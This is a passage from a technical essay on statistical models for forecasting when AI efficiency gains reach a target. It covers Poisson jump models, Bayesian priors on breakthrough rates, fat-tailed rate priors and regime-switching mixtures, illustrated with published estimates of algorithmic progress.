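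The correction of 0.05 OOM is much smaller than the uncertainty about the trend. Whitfill and colleagues derive a rate of algorithmic progress from the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, after subtracting the growth in training computation. Their central estimate is about 3.5 times a year, or 0.55 OOM, with a 95 percent interval from 0.29 to 1.57 OOM. The correction becomes important when a forecaster assumes larger or more frequent jumps, because omitting it can then produce most of the early tail.

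### How large the jumps are

In the next table, the rate stays at one jump every twenty years and only the jump sizes change. Each entry is the chance of arrival within four years.

| Jump size | Full trend, no noise | Compensated, no noise | Full trend, with noise | Compensated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 OOM | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Exponential, average 1 OOM | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
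| Exactly 2 OOM | 18% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 3.2% |

With jumps of exactly 2 OOM, compensation appears to cut the probability by a factor of ten if yearly noise is ignored. On the full trend, 2 OOM remain after four years of drift, so one jump is just enough. Compensation lowers the drift to 0.4 OOM per year and leaves 2.4 OOM, so two jumps are necessary. Yearly noise makes this threshold less sharp and reduces the factor to about three. A spread of jump sizes is safer than a fixed size, because a fixed size makes the forecast sensitive to differences of a few tenths of an OOM, and no one knows the size of the next breakthrough that precisely.

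A forecaster can also hold the expected contribution of jumps at 0.05 OOM a year while making them larger and rarer. With exponentially distributed jump sizes and compensation, the chance of arrival within four years is 0.8 percent if jumps average 0.5 OOM and come every ten years on average. It rises to 2.5 percent at 1 OOM every twenty years and 3.3 percent at 2 OOM every forty years, then falls to 2.9 percent at 4 OOM every eighty years. Once most jumps are large enough to cover the remaining distance, increasing their size adds little to the probability, and the lower frequency reduces it. The variance of the total gain keeps rising even as this probability falls, so it is a poor guide to the chance of early arrival.

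An exponential distribution looks thin-tailed, but the sizes are in OOM. The multiplier M = 10^J has a much heavier tail:

P(M > m) = P(J > log10(m)) = e^(−log10(m)) = m^(−0.43).

This is a power law, in which a jump exceeds a factor of 100 with probability 14 percent and a factor of a million with probability 0.25 percent. An exponent below 1 makes the average multiplier infinite, because the size of the jumps grows faster than their probability falls. With exponentially distributed sizes, the average multiplier is finite only if jumps average less than 0.43 OOM, a factor of about 2.7. Li and colleagues use the same family of size distributions and find the same condition. Merton avoided the problem by assuming an upper limit on the size of price jumps.

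The infinite average makes expected efficiency in ten years meaningless in this model, along with any cost or benefit proportional to it. The arrival date is unaffected, because a jump of 20 OOM reaches the goal no sooner than a jump of 4. If the forecaster limits every jump to 3 OOM and compensates for the slightly smaller average, the chance of arrival within four years is still 2.5 percent. Such a limit is reasonable anyway, since there is presumably a ceiling on what software alone can achieve.

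Changing the family of distributions also makes little difference to the example. If jumps in efficiency had the log-normal spread that Erdil and Sevilla estimated for benchmark improvements and an average of 1 OOM, a single jump would exceed 2.2 OOM with probability 9.9 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for the exponential. Jumps above 6 OOM are about four times as likely under the log-normal, but they are far larger than the example requires.

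The historical record provides little evidence about the average jump size. Jumps may get smaller over time because researchers look for the easiest improvements first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that this makes a single insight with a very large effect harder to find, even within one subproblem. A forecaster could model this by shrinking the average jump by a few percent a year. If jumps do shrink, extrapolating from the rate and sizes of past jumps would overstate the expected contribution of future ones.

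### Estimating the rate from few or no events

The recent history of language-model training contains either no breakthroughs or one, depending on how one measures the transformer's effect. If there were none, dividing the number of breakthroughs by the number of years would give a rate of zero, which would wrongly rule out future breakthroughs. Bayesian estimation avoids this by starting with a range of possible rates and updating it with the observed data.

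The usual starting point for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). One can think of a as a number of imaginary earlier events and b as the imaginary years in which they happened. After n real events in T years, the updated distribution is a gamma with a + n events in b + T years. The chance of no event in the next t years, averaged over all possible rates, is

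((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + n).

A Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for a forecaster with no prior information. It gives the same answer whether the forecaster works with the rate or the average wait, and for a Poisson rate it is equivalent to having seen half an event in zero years. After n breakthroughs in T years, the probability of none in the next t years is then (T / (T + t))^(n + 0.5). With 13 years of records and a four-year forecast, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 13 percent if there have been none so far and 33 percent if there has been one. The average estimate of λ is 0.038 a year in the first case and 0.115 in the second. The 90 percent range for λ is wide in both cases, from 0.0002 to 0.15 in the first and from 0.014 to 0.30 in the second.

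When T is zero, the formula under the Jeffreys prior gives a 100 percent chance of a breakthrough in any future period, however short. A few years of data remove this absurd result, but the prior still affects the probability after 13 years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, dealt with the same difficulty when he estimated the hazard for an event with no precedent, the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of success on the next trial after N failures as 1 / (N + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2019 as a failed trial gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20 percent by 2036. But the rule also implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research, and Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) puts the implied chance within the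 first ten years at 91 percent.

Davidson replaced the 50 percent with a first-trial probability p based on other ambitious technologies, and chose how strongly to hold that view through a number of "virtual successes" v. After N failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

v / (v/p + N).

In Epoch AI's illustration, the first-trial probability is 1/100. After 100 failures it falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson preferred one virtual success and a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100 a year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and trials starting in 1956, he got a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He also weighed other ways of counting trials, and his overall central estimate was 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent.

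The same method works for breakthroughs if we replace virtual successes with imaginary events in the gamma prior. The table gives the chance of at least one breakthrough in the next four years.

| Prior for the rate | No breakthrough in 13 years | One breakthrough in 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 13% | 33% |
| One imaginary event in 20 years | 11% | 20% |
| One imaginary event in 50 years | 6% | 12% |

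The choice of prior matters about as much as whether the transformer counts. If a forecaster starts out expecting one breakthrough every fifty years, thirteen years without one lower the average rate only from 0.020 to 0.016 per year. Davidson similarly concluded that decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence that it is unlikely soon, and that a very low estimate has to come mainly from a low first-trial probability.

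A large disadvantage of his framework for near-term forecasts is that it treats each year as a fresh attempt at AGI and ignores how far current systems have to go. Epoch AI lists this among the framework's weaknesses. A jump model applies the hazard to a smaller event, a single breakthrough, and tracks the remaining distance to AGI in orders of magnitude (OOM), so an early breakthrough may still leave most of that distance to cover.

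The rate and the size distribution must also describe the same events. In the running example, λ = 0.05 covers jumps of every size. Only 37 percent of them exceed 1 OOM, so breakthroughs as defined earlier occur about once every 54 years. A forecaster who estimates λ by counting only breakthroughs above 1 OOM must use a size distribution that starts at 1 OOM. If each jump is 1 OOM plus an exponential excess averaging another 1 OOM, and λ is still 0.05, the compensated chance of arrival within four years is 5.7 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

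The drift compensation should also match the number of breakthroughs counted. If the past 13 years contained none, the historical trend is all smooth progress and needs no reduction. With the Jeffreys estimate of the rate and jumps of at least 1 OOM, the chance of arrival within four years is then 6 percent. If the transformer counts, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate at 2017 scale implies an excess of 1.39 OOM, and removing that from the 13-year trend lowers the drift to 0.39 OOM a year. The higher jump rate outweighs the lower drift, and the probability rises to 15 percent. Counting this one disputed event therefore more than doubles the early-tail probability, even after the forecaster corrects for double counting.

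### A rate that changes over time

A constant λ assumes that a year of research in 2030 is as likely to produce a breakthrough as a year in 2015, although far more people and computers now work on the problem. Too few breakthroughs have occurred to test this assumption. Li and colleagues calculate how many arrivals an observer needs to distinguish a constant rate from one that rises after each arrival. If the observer knows the initial rate and accepts a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, the number is roughly 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ is the rise in the natural log of the rate from one arrival to the next. If each breakthrough raised the rate by 10 percent, the observer would need about 15 breakthroughs, and language-model training has had at most one.

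The forecaster can instead tie the rate to research effort. If R(t) is the amount of effort in year t, a simple version is

λ(t) = λ(0) × R(t) / R(0).

The expected number of jumps over a period is then the sum of λ(t) over that period, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. If effort grows by 20 percent a year, the expected number in four years rises from 0.20 to 0.29. With exponentially distributed jump sizes and the drift held at 0.45, the chance of arrival within four years rises from 2.5 to 3.8 percent. AI systems that do research would raise R(t) further and could make it depend on past progress.

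Proportionality may overstate the hazard, since ideas can become harder to find as a field matures. Davidson allows for this with two alternatives to calendar years. One counts each 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years as a trial, so a field has to keep growing to maintain the same hazard. The other counts each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4 percent with calendar years to 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computation, because he expected both inputs to grow quickly.

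### Breakthroughs that lead to others

Independence is doubtful too. A new design can make several further improvements possible. If so, breakthroughs come in clusters, and a recent one raises the chance of the next.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) finds this pattern in an abstract setting. It studies the shortest program that can reproduce a given string of data within a limited running time. As the limit rises, shorter programs become usable, and a sudden drop in length counts as a breakthrough in compression. The paper proves that the chance of another drop declines exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments on three simple computing systems gave consistent results. This is only a loose analogy for AI research, because time here means computing time on one string, and there are no researchers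 who could move on to another problem. Still, a long quiet period in this setting makes another breakthrough less likely, whereas in a Poisson model with known λ it carries no information about the next arrival.

A self-exciting (Hawkes) process allows jumps to cluster. Each jump raises the hazard, which then decays to its base level. If each jump directly triggers α further jumps on average, with α below 1, the long-run rate is the base rate divided by 1 − α. With α = 0.5, a long-run rate of 0.05 requires a base rate of 0.025.

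In the extreme case where all follow-up jumps happen immediately, the chance of any jump in four years falls from 18 to 9.5 percent, but the chance of arrival within four years rises from 2.5 to 3.0 percent. Clusters are less frequent than the separate jumps were, but each brings two jumps on average. Slower follow-ups would make this rise smaller, because some would come after the four years end. The current state of the field matters more than this average effect. The hazard starts above 0.05 if a breakthrough has just happened and near 0.025 after a long quiet period.

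Clustering also makes the estimate of λ less certain. If one breakthrough leads to another soon after, a forecaster who counts them as two independent events will be too confident about the base rate.

### Delayed effects

In the basic model, efficiency rises on the day of the discovery. Besides the dependence on scale discussed earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives reasons to expect a delay. Developers may have to adapt an innovation to existing hardware, and it has to fit their existing software and habits. If progress beyond current AI depends on a major conceptual breakthrough, these obstacles could add many years.

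To include a delay, the forecaster draws a discovery date for each jump and adds a waiting time before the jump affects efficiency. With a fixed delay of two years, only discoveries made in the first two years can take effect within four years, so the chance of a jump taking effect in that time falls from 2.5 to 1.2 percent.

But that calculation assumes no discoveries are already waiting for adoption. If researchers have been making discoveries at the same constant rate for years, those from the past two years will take effect during the next two, and they exactly replace the ones made too late to take effect in the early period. The early probability is then 2.5 percent again. The same holds for random delays, provided they are independent and follow the same distribution for every discovery. A delay is a reason to lower the forecast only if the forecaster has looked at recent research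 and found little that could still become a breakthrough. That is hard to establish from the small experiments in which researchers first try new methods.

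## Fat-tailed priors on the rate of efficiency gains

Upward jumps can bring AI earlier than the trend suggests, but never later. A forecaster who doubts the trend itself can widen the forecast in both directions by putting a prior on the growth rate. Efficiency then grows smoothly in every simulated future, but at a different rate in each. The shape of the prior determines how many futures are very fast and how many are very slow.

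### From an unknown rate to an arrival date

The arrival time is still T = G / g, so efficiency reaches the goal by year t whenever g is at least G / t. If F(x) is the probability that the rate is at most x, then

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − F(G / t).

Differentiating gives the density of the arrival time in terms of the density f of the rate:

density of T at t = f(G / t) × G / t².

Forecasters often give the rate a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of g is normal. The logarithm of T is log G minus log g, so the arrival time is lognormal too. In the running example, let the rate have a median of 0.5 OOM a year and a 90 percent interval from 0.25 to 1. The standard deviation of ln g is ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.42. The median arrival time stays at 8 years, the 10th percentile is 4.7 years and the 90th is 13.7. The chance of arrival within four years is 5 percent, compared with one in 75 billion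 when the forecaster knew the rate exactly. The chance that arrival takes more than 16 years is also 5 percent.

These tails depend on each simulated future keeping the same rate from year to year. If the simulation drew a new rate every year from the same distribution, fast and slow years would partly cancel out, and the chance of arrival within four years would fall to about 0.2 percent.

### The same interval with a fatter tail

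A Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails fall off as a power of the distance from the center. A parameter called the degrees of freedom sets how fast they fall, and when it is large, the distribution is almost normal. The table replaces the normal distribution for ln g with a Student-t that has 3 degrees of freedom and is scaled so that the 90 percent interval for the rate still runs from 0.25 to 1 OOM a year.

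| Arrival | Lognormal rate | Student-t on the log of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.00004% | 0.3% |
| Within 2 years | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Within 3 years | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Within 4 years | 5% | 5% |
| Within 6 years | 25% | 20% |
| After more than 16 years | 5% | 5% |
| After more than 32 years | 0.05% | 0.9% |

Arrival within two years is about 18 times as likely under the Student-t, although both forecasts give the same probability of arrival within four years. The Student-t forecast is also narrower in the middle of the range, with an 80 percent interval from 4.9 to 13.0 years. The comparison depends on where the forecaster matches the two curves. If the curves match at the 25th and 75th percentiles instead, the Student-t gives an 8 percent chance of arrival within four years and a 1.7 percent chance within two.

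Even a carefully chosen 90 percent interval does not determine the far tail. Arrival within two years requires efficiency to grow at least 100-fold a year, and a forecaster who cares about that outcome has to judge its probability directly.

### Where a Student-t comes from

A Student-t is a principled choice because forecasters usually have to estimate the size of their errors from a few data points. A normally distributed error divided by its true standard deviation is still normal. But errors in a short record can vary little by chance, so the estimated standard deviation is sometimes far too small, and dividing an error by it gives a ratio that is far too large. With m observations, this ratio follows a Student-t with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

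Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the costs of 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a constant drift, and estimated the drift from the m most recent yearly changes. The error of a forecast τ years ahead is then

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of τ yearly shocks.

For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the variance of the error is (τ + τ²/m) times the yearly variance. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged drift, which contributes more once τ exceeds m. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates, usually with only five yearly changes. Once they allowed for some correlation between successive shocks, the errors for different technologies and horizons fell close to a single curve.

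They found little evidence that the shocks had heavy tails. The fat tails in their forecasts therefore come from short records and are not evidence of leaps in the technology. Some of their series contained clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

In the running example, year-to-year noise can explain only part of the spread in the prior. With 13 yearly changes and noise of 0.15 OOM a year, the 90 percent interval for the rate would run from 0.43 to 0.57 OOM a year. The noise may well be larger, since Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically. Extrapolating their fitted line to 0.5 OOM a year gives yearly noise of about 0.39 OOM, but that widens the interval only to 0.31 to 0.69. An interval as wide as 0.25 to 1 must therefore also reflect doubts about how researchers measure efficiency.

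Forecasters can include such doubts by treating the published estimates as a sample. If the logarithms of four estimates were independent draws from one normal distribution with an unknown variance, the next draw would follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Independent estimates are hard to get, though. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extrapolate costs over time with ones that extrapolate them over cumulative production. The two methods' errors were mostly similar in direction and size, so agreement between the methods was only weak evidence that either was right.

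### Rates near zero and doubling times

A prior that allows rates close to zero can make the average arrival time infinite. If the density of g at zero, f(0), is positive, then the density of T is about f(0) × G / t² for large t. The mean is the integral of t times this density. For large t the integrand is about f(0) × G / t, so the integral diverges.

A normal distribution for the rate gives no finite mean arrival time, even if its center is far from zero, and it also gives some probability to efficiency falling forever. The lognormal avoids both problems because it allows only positive rates and its density vanishes quickly enough near zero. Its mean arrival time in the example is 8.7 years. A Student-t on the log of the rate makes the mean infinite again because it gives too much probability to futures with almost no progress. The median and percentiles remain well defined, so a forecaster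 should report those.

The forecast also depends on whether the forecaster thinks in growth rates or doubling times. The doubling time is 0.30 / g, so rates between 0.25 and 1 OOM a year correspond to doubling times between 1.2 and 0.3 years. If all rates in this range are equally likely, the median rate is 0.625 and the median arrival is 6.4 years. If instead all doubling times in the range are equally likely, arrival is equally likely at any point between 4 and 16 years, with a median of 10. The chance of arrival within five years is 27 percent in the first case and 8 percent in the second, even though both priors look neutral and cover the same range. A prior that is symmetric in the logarithm, such as the lognormal, gives the same forecast in either unit.

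Doubling times are especially misleading when the data can't establish that there is growth. As the growth rate falls through zero, the doubling time rises toward infinity, then jumps to large negative values. For example, Ho and colleagues found an interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months for progress without transformers. Taken literally, this interval includes infinitely fast growth (a doubling time of zero) and excludes stagnation (an infinite doubling time), even though stagnation is one of the possibilities that such noisy data are least able to rule out.

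### Limits on the rate and on the total gain

A forecaster may want to cut off the fat tail at some maximum rate. If rates above 2 OOM a year are impossible, the chance of arrival within two years falls to zero under both priors. The chance of arrival within four years falls from 5 to 4.1 percent under the Student-t and barely changes under the lognormal. There is some reason for a cap, since sustaining a 100-fold gain every year requires a steady supply of new methods, and developers need time to test each one. But no one knows where to set the cap, and under a fat-tailed prior that choice largely determines the probability in the far tail.

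Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines a prior on the rate of efficiency gains with a ceiling on the total gain. It simulates the rate by multiplying two draws. The first is a baseline from computer vision, normally distributed with a mean of 0.55 OOM a year and a standard deviation of 0.156. The second is a lognormal multiplier, with a median of about 0.66, for how far progress in vision carries over to transformative AI. The resulting median rate is about 0.36 OOM a year. The ceiling, which Epoch AI took from an internal poll, has a median of 5.2 OOM and a 90 percent range from about 1.8 to 15.

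If V is the efficiency multiplier without a ceiling and L is the largest possible multiplier, the model sets

efficiency = L × (1 − e^(−V/L)).

When V is a tenth of L, this reduces efficiency by only 5 percent. Progress therefore barely slows until the last order of magnitude, and the ceiling has little effect on a forecast unless it is near or below the goal.

If measured from today in the running example, about 34 percent of these ceilings would be below 4 OOM, and in those cases better software alone would never reach the goal. With the lognormal rate, the ceiling cuts the chance of arrival within four years from 5 to 3.3 percent and moves the median from 8 to 10.8 years. It has by far its largest effect on the late tail, because the goal is never reached in about a third of futures. A lognormal rate also gives an infinite expected multiplier at every future date, however narrow the prior.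 A ceiling with a fixed maximum would make the expected multiplier finite, but Epoch AI's ceiling does not, because its size in OOM is also lognormal.

### Current estimates of the rate

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues is the usual historical reference. It finds that the computation required for pretraining halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is close to threefold progress a year, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.80 OOM a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year. When Ho and colleagues combined the results of their ten best-performing formulas, the median hardly moved, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. The fast end of that interval is 2.4 OOM a year, which would reach the example's goal in 20 months. Uncertainty about the right formula therefore produces a much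 fatter tail than the error within a single formula.

The Rosetta Stone paper of December 2025 estimates about sixfold progress a year. Ho and colleagues assumed there that a model's capability score C depends on its training computation F as

C = k × ln F + b,

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the software. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, computation would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to have the same effect. The full range across their estimates was 1 to 50 times a year.

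Also in December 2025, MIRI estimated that the computation needed to match a capability some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It calls this catch-up progress. For each of several scores on a capability index, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached the score with less computation than any earlier model. The median slope was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, and a subjectively weighted mean was 1.76.

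Other recent estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a lognormal prior with a median of 0.40 OOM a year. Its main source tracks the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, and the other three concern training. The last column of the table shows how long the example's 4 OOM would take at each central estimate.

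| Source | What it measures | Central estimate per year | OOM a year | Range per year | Years to 4 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times | 0.43 | 1.8 to 6.4 times | 9.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, most capable models | 6 times | 0.78 | 1 to 50 times | 5.1 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1.21 to 1.76 | 2 to 200 times (author's overall view) | 2.3 to 3.3 |
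| Tadepalli | Mainly running costs at fixed performance | 2.5 times | 0.40 | 1.5 to 7.5 times | 10.0 |
| Epoch AI, a researcher's best guess | All training | 10 times | 1.00 | 2 to 50 times | 4.0 |

Two of the ranges can imply some chance that efficiency will decline, which is a version of the problem with rates near zero. The MIRI analysis estimates 20-fold progress a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. In OOM, these figures are 1.3, 0.3 and 2.3, so the interval is symmetric in the rate, g. The obvious model is a normal distribution for g, which is the same as a lognormal distribution for the yearly multiplier, and it gives about a 5 percent chance of decline. The 2-to-50 range leads to a similar result. Tadepalli's lognormal describes g, so it rules out negative rates. A forecaster who borrows a "lognormal" estimate therefore needs to check whether it applies to the rate or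 the multiplier.

The choice of prior can matter more than anything else in a model. In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI progress could keep accelerating through software alone, learning the efficiency rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 24 percent for learning all the other inputs together.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is measurement error. In the Rosetta Stone paper, the parameter k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models with four models each. The first two families imply four- to fivefold progress a year, and the third implies 20-fold. A lower k means less of the improvement came from computation and more from software. The estimated rate is one uncertain number divided by another, and it has a fat upper tail because the denominator might be small. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third family's result but had no strong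 reason to exclude it.

Much of this error cancels in G / g if the forecaster also used k to convert the remaining capability gap into 4 OOM, because an error in k then changes both G and g. It doesn't cancel if G comes from an unrelated argument, such as a comparison with the human brain.

Slopes fitted through record-setting models can depend heavily on individual releases. MIRI's slopes range from 2 times a year at one capability threshold to 30,000 times at another. The higher slope starts from xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic followed about a week later with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of similar capability with much less estimated computation. The field did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Removing Grok 3 and another compute-intensive model lowers the weighted mean from about 57 to 44 times a year and leaves the median at 16. Epoch AI describes a similar case in which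 GPT-5 appeared a month after Grok 4 with about a fifth of the computation, which extrapolates to a factor of 5^12 a year.

Statistical models can also be wrong in ways their intervals don't cover. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times too fast, according to Epoch AI.

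Other differences are matters of definition. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from the first model, for example by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training computation. That looks like a gain of 1.5 orders of magnitude if one ignores the computation used to train the teacher, but a developer with no teacher could not have achieved it. Reasoning models also score higher partly because they use more computation when they answer, which estimates based on training computation leave out.

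How important algorithms appear also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes them look unimportant, because older methods can reach it with a little more computation. Older methods might need an enormous amount of computation to reach a hard target, so algorithms seem to explain almost all of the gain.

Finally, the rate itself may have changed. The 2024 study's data end in 2023, before reasoning models, and MIRI's data begin that year. The growth rate of capability scores nearly doubled in 2024, so some of the gap between threefold and sixfold progress could be real acceleration. It is hard to know how much, because the newer studies also measured performance differently and included different kinds of training.

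These sources of disagreement call for different changes to a forecast. Measurement error is a good reason to widen the prior. Different definitions are a reason to choose the estimate that matches G, since the average of a catch-up rate and a frontier rate describes neither. If the rate really varies over time, the assumption of a constant g is wrong.

Four central estimates put efficiency gains at 3, 3, 6 and 16 times a year, where the second 3 is the figure Epoch AI lists for the study of time horizons by Whitfill and colleagues. A lognormal distribution with this sample's mean and standard deviation gives a 90 percent interval of 0.33 to 1.41 OOM a year, while a Student-t that allows for the small sample gives 0.21 to 2.2. Dropping the 16, because it measures catch-up, would narrow the lognormal interval to between 0.35 and 0.89. At the fast end, the choice of studies therefore matters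 about as much as the choice of distribution. The three remaining estimates may not be independent, since Anson Ho is the first author of two of the studies.

### Hobbhahn's objection to fixed values

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued that the forecasts from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model were overconfident because it used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. He wanted to replace these values with distributions that change over time.

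Hobbhahn also thought Cotra's assumed rate of progress was too slow. Cotra assumed that the computation required would halve every 2 to 3.5 years. Hobbhahn's best guess was every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and his aggressive version used 1 to 1.3. He argued that transformers were improving faster than the vision models behind earlier estimates, and that Cotra's model left out software that gets more from each chip and the help AI gives researchers. In the running example, his best guess would put arrival 17 to 21 years away, compared with 27 to 47 years at Cotra's rates.

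Hobbhahn's best-guess version moved the median for transformative AI from about 2052 to 2036. Faster algorithms account for only part of that change, because he also lowered the computation required and reweighted Cotra's methods of estimating it. He kept fixed values in the revised model and used his judgment to widen his personal forecast.

Replacing Hobbhahn's fixed values with a distribution over his own range would not have helped much. His best guess of 1.3 to 1.6 years is entirely above the 95 percent interval that Ho and colleagues later published for language models, which ends at 14.3 months. By December 2023, Hobbhahn considered even his aggressive version too conservative. A prior protects against such errors only if it extends well beyond the values the forecaster finds reasonable at the time.

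### Breakthroughs or ignorance of the trend

A wide prior on a constant rate mostly represents ignorance of the trend. Each simulated future keeps the same rate throughout, so none contains a breakthrough relative to its own trend. A future with gains of 2 OOM a year exceeds the historical trend by 1.5 OOM every year, which would count as a breakthrough under the example's definition. But in the model, this faster growth begins immediately and continues forever, without any discovery to start it.

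A prior on a constant rate responds to new data differently from a jump model. Suppose efficiency rises by exactly 0.5 OOM over the next year, and yearly noise is 0.15 OOM. Under the lognormal prior, the chance that the true rate is at least 1 OOM a year falls from 5 percent to about one in 18,000. In a jump model with a known hazard rate, a year without a breakthrough leaves the chance of one in the following year unchanged. A forecaster who thinks a breakthrough is still possible after a long run of ordinary years can't express that belief with a prior on a constant rate.

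This also limits how wide the prior can reasonably be today, since researchers already have more than a decade of data. A wide prior still makes sense if the main errors affect every year in the same way, as an error in k would, because more years of the same data would not remove them.

The two models also imply different amounts of warning. At a constant rate, reaching the goal within two years requires efficiency to grow at least 100-fold in the first year, and developers would probably notice within months. A large jump could reach the goal after a year in which nothing unusual happened.

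## Mixtures of trend continuation and regime change

Many forecasters believe that the present trend will probably continue but might give way to a faster or slower one. A mixture represents this belief by dividing the probability between the trend and its alternatives, whereas a prior on a constant rate makes each simulated future fast or slow from the start.

### Fixed weights and random switching dates

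In a static mixture, the forecaster describes several complete scenarios, gives each a fixed weight and averages their forecasts. With weights w1, w2 and so on, which add up to 1,

P(T ≤ t) = w1 × F1(t) + w2 × F2(t) + ...,

where Fi(t) is the chance of arrival by year t if scenario i is true. One scenario holds from the start, and the forecaster doesn't know which.

A switching model instead starts every future on the present trend and changes the growth rate at a random date S. With a constant hazard h, the chance of a switch by year s is 1 − e^(−hs). If the rate is g0 before the switch and g1 after it, the gain by a later year t is

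X(t) = g0 × S + g1 × (t − S).

Suppose the running example has a 3 percent yearly hazard of moving from 0.5 to 2 OOM a year. To gain 4 OOM within four years, efficiency must grow at the fast rate for at least 16 months, so the switch has to come in the first 2.67 years, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.03 × 2.67), or 7.7 percent. The probability of gaining 4 OOM within two years is zero, because even at the fast rate it takes two full years, so the switch would have to happen immediately.

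The table compares this model with a static mixture that puts the same 7.7 percent probability on a fast regime already being under way. The table also includes a 3 percent hazard of progress stalling at 0.1 OOM a year. In the last column, both hazards operate, and whichever switch happens first is permanent.

| Arrival | Fixed 7.7% weight on 2 OOM a year | 3% hazard of 2 OOM a year | 3% hazard of 0.1 OOM a year | Both hazards |
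|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 7.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Within 3 years | 7.7% | 3.9% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Within 4 years | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Within 6 years | 7.7% | 14.8% | 0% | 13.7% |
| After more than 14 years | 0% | 0% | 17.7% | 16.1% |
| After more than 32 years | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | 5.7% |

The median is 8 years in every column, so publishing only the median would hide all these differences. The static mixture puts its whole early tail at exactly two years, while the switching model spreads it between two and eight years.

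The chance of early arrival depends more on the hazard than on the speed of the new regime. Raising the new rate from 2 to 3 OOM a year lifts the chance of arrival within four years only to 9.2 percent, and no rate could lift it above 11.3 percent, the chance that a switch happens at all in that time. Doubling the hazard instead raises it to 14.8 percent. The new regime also has to be much faster than the old one to make arrival within four years more likely. If growth only doubled to 1 OOM a year, about the same proportional increase as in the growth of capability scores in 2024, reaching the goal would take four years even if the switch happened immediately.

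A year of ordinary growth reduces the probability of the fast scenario in the static mixture to nearly zero, just as it did for the fast rates in the lognormal prior. The switching model behaves like the jump model, and its hazard stays at 3 percent.

### Slowdowns

A hazard of stalling shifts the average arrival date more than an equal hazard of acceleration does. If progress stalls immediately, reaching the goal takes 40 years. If it stalls in year 7, with seven eighths of the distance covered, the rest takes another five years. On average, a 3 percent hazard of stalling delays arrival by 3.6 years, while a 3 percent hazard of acceleration brings it forward by 0.7 years.

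Slower growth in computation is one plausible cause of the stall in the example. Whitfill and colleagues derive that, in their model, the growth rate of task length must be proportional to that of computation. If software efficiency followed the same rule, an 80% fall in the growth rate of research computation would cut the trend from 0.5 to 0.1 OOM a year, as in the example. Their model also rules out acceleration driven by software alone, so it can inform the slow component of a mixture but not the fast one.

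A constant hazard describes such a slowdown poorly if its cause has a likely date. Training runs are more likely to hit limits on spending or electricity as they grow, so the forecaster can raise the hazard in the years when developers expect to reach those limits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similarly wide range of paths to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau (for instance, because of shortages of data or energy), continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. These paths can serve as components of a mixture, but the forecaster must still choose their weights and growth rates. Some models, including the AI Futures Project's, derive the acceleration from AI's contribution to research instead of assigning it a hazard rate.

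### Models that learn from past regimes

Economists have long estimated switching models from data. In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series and the Business Cycle* (1989), James Hamilton let the growth of the US economy alternate between two unobserved states. In its simplest form the model is

growth(t) = μ(Z(t)) + noise,

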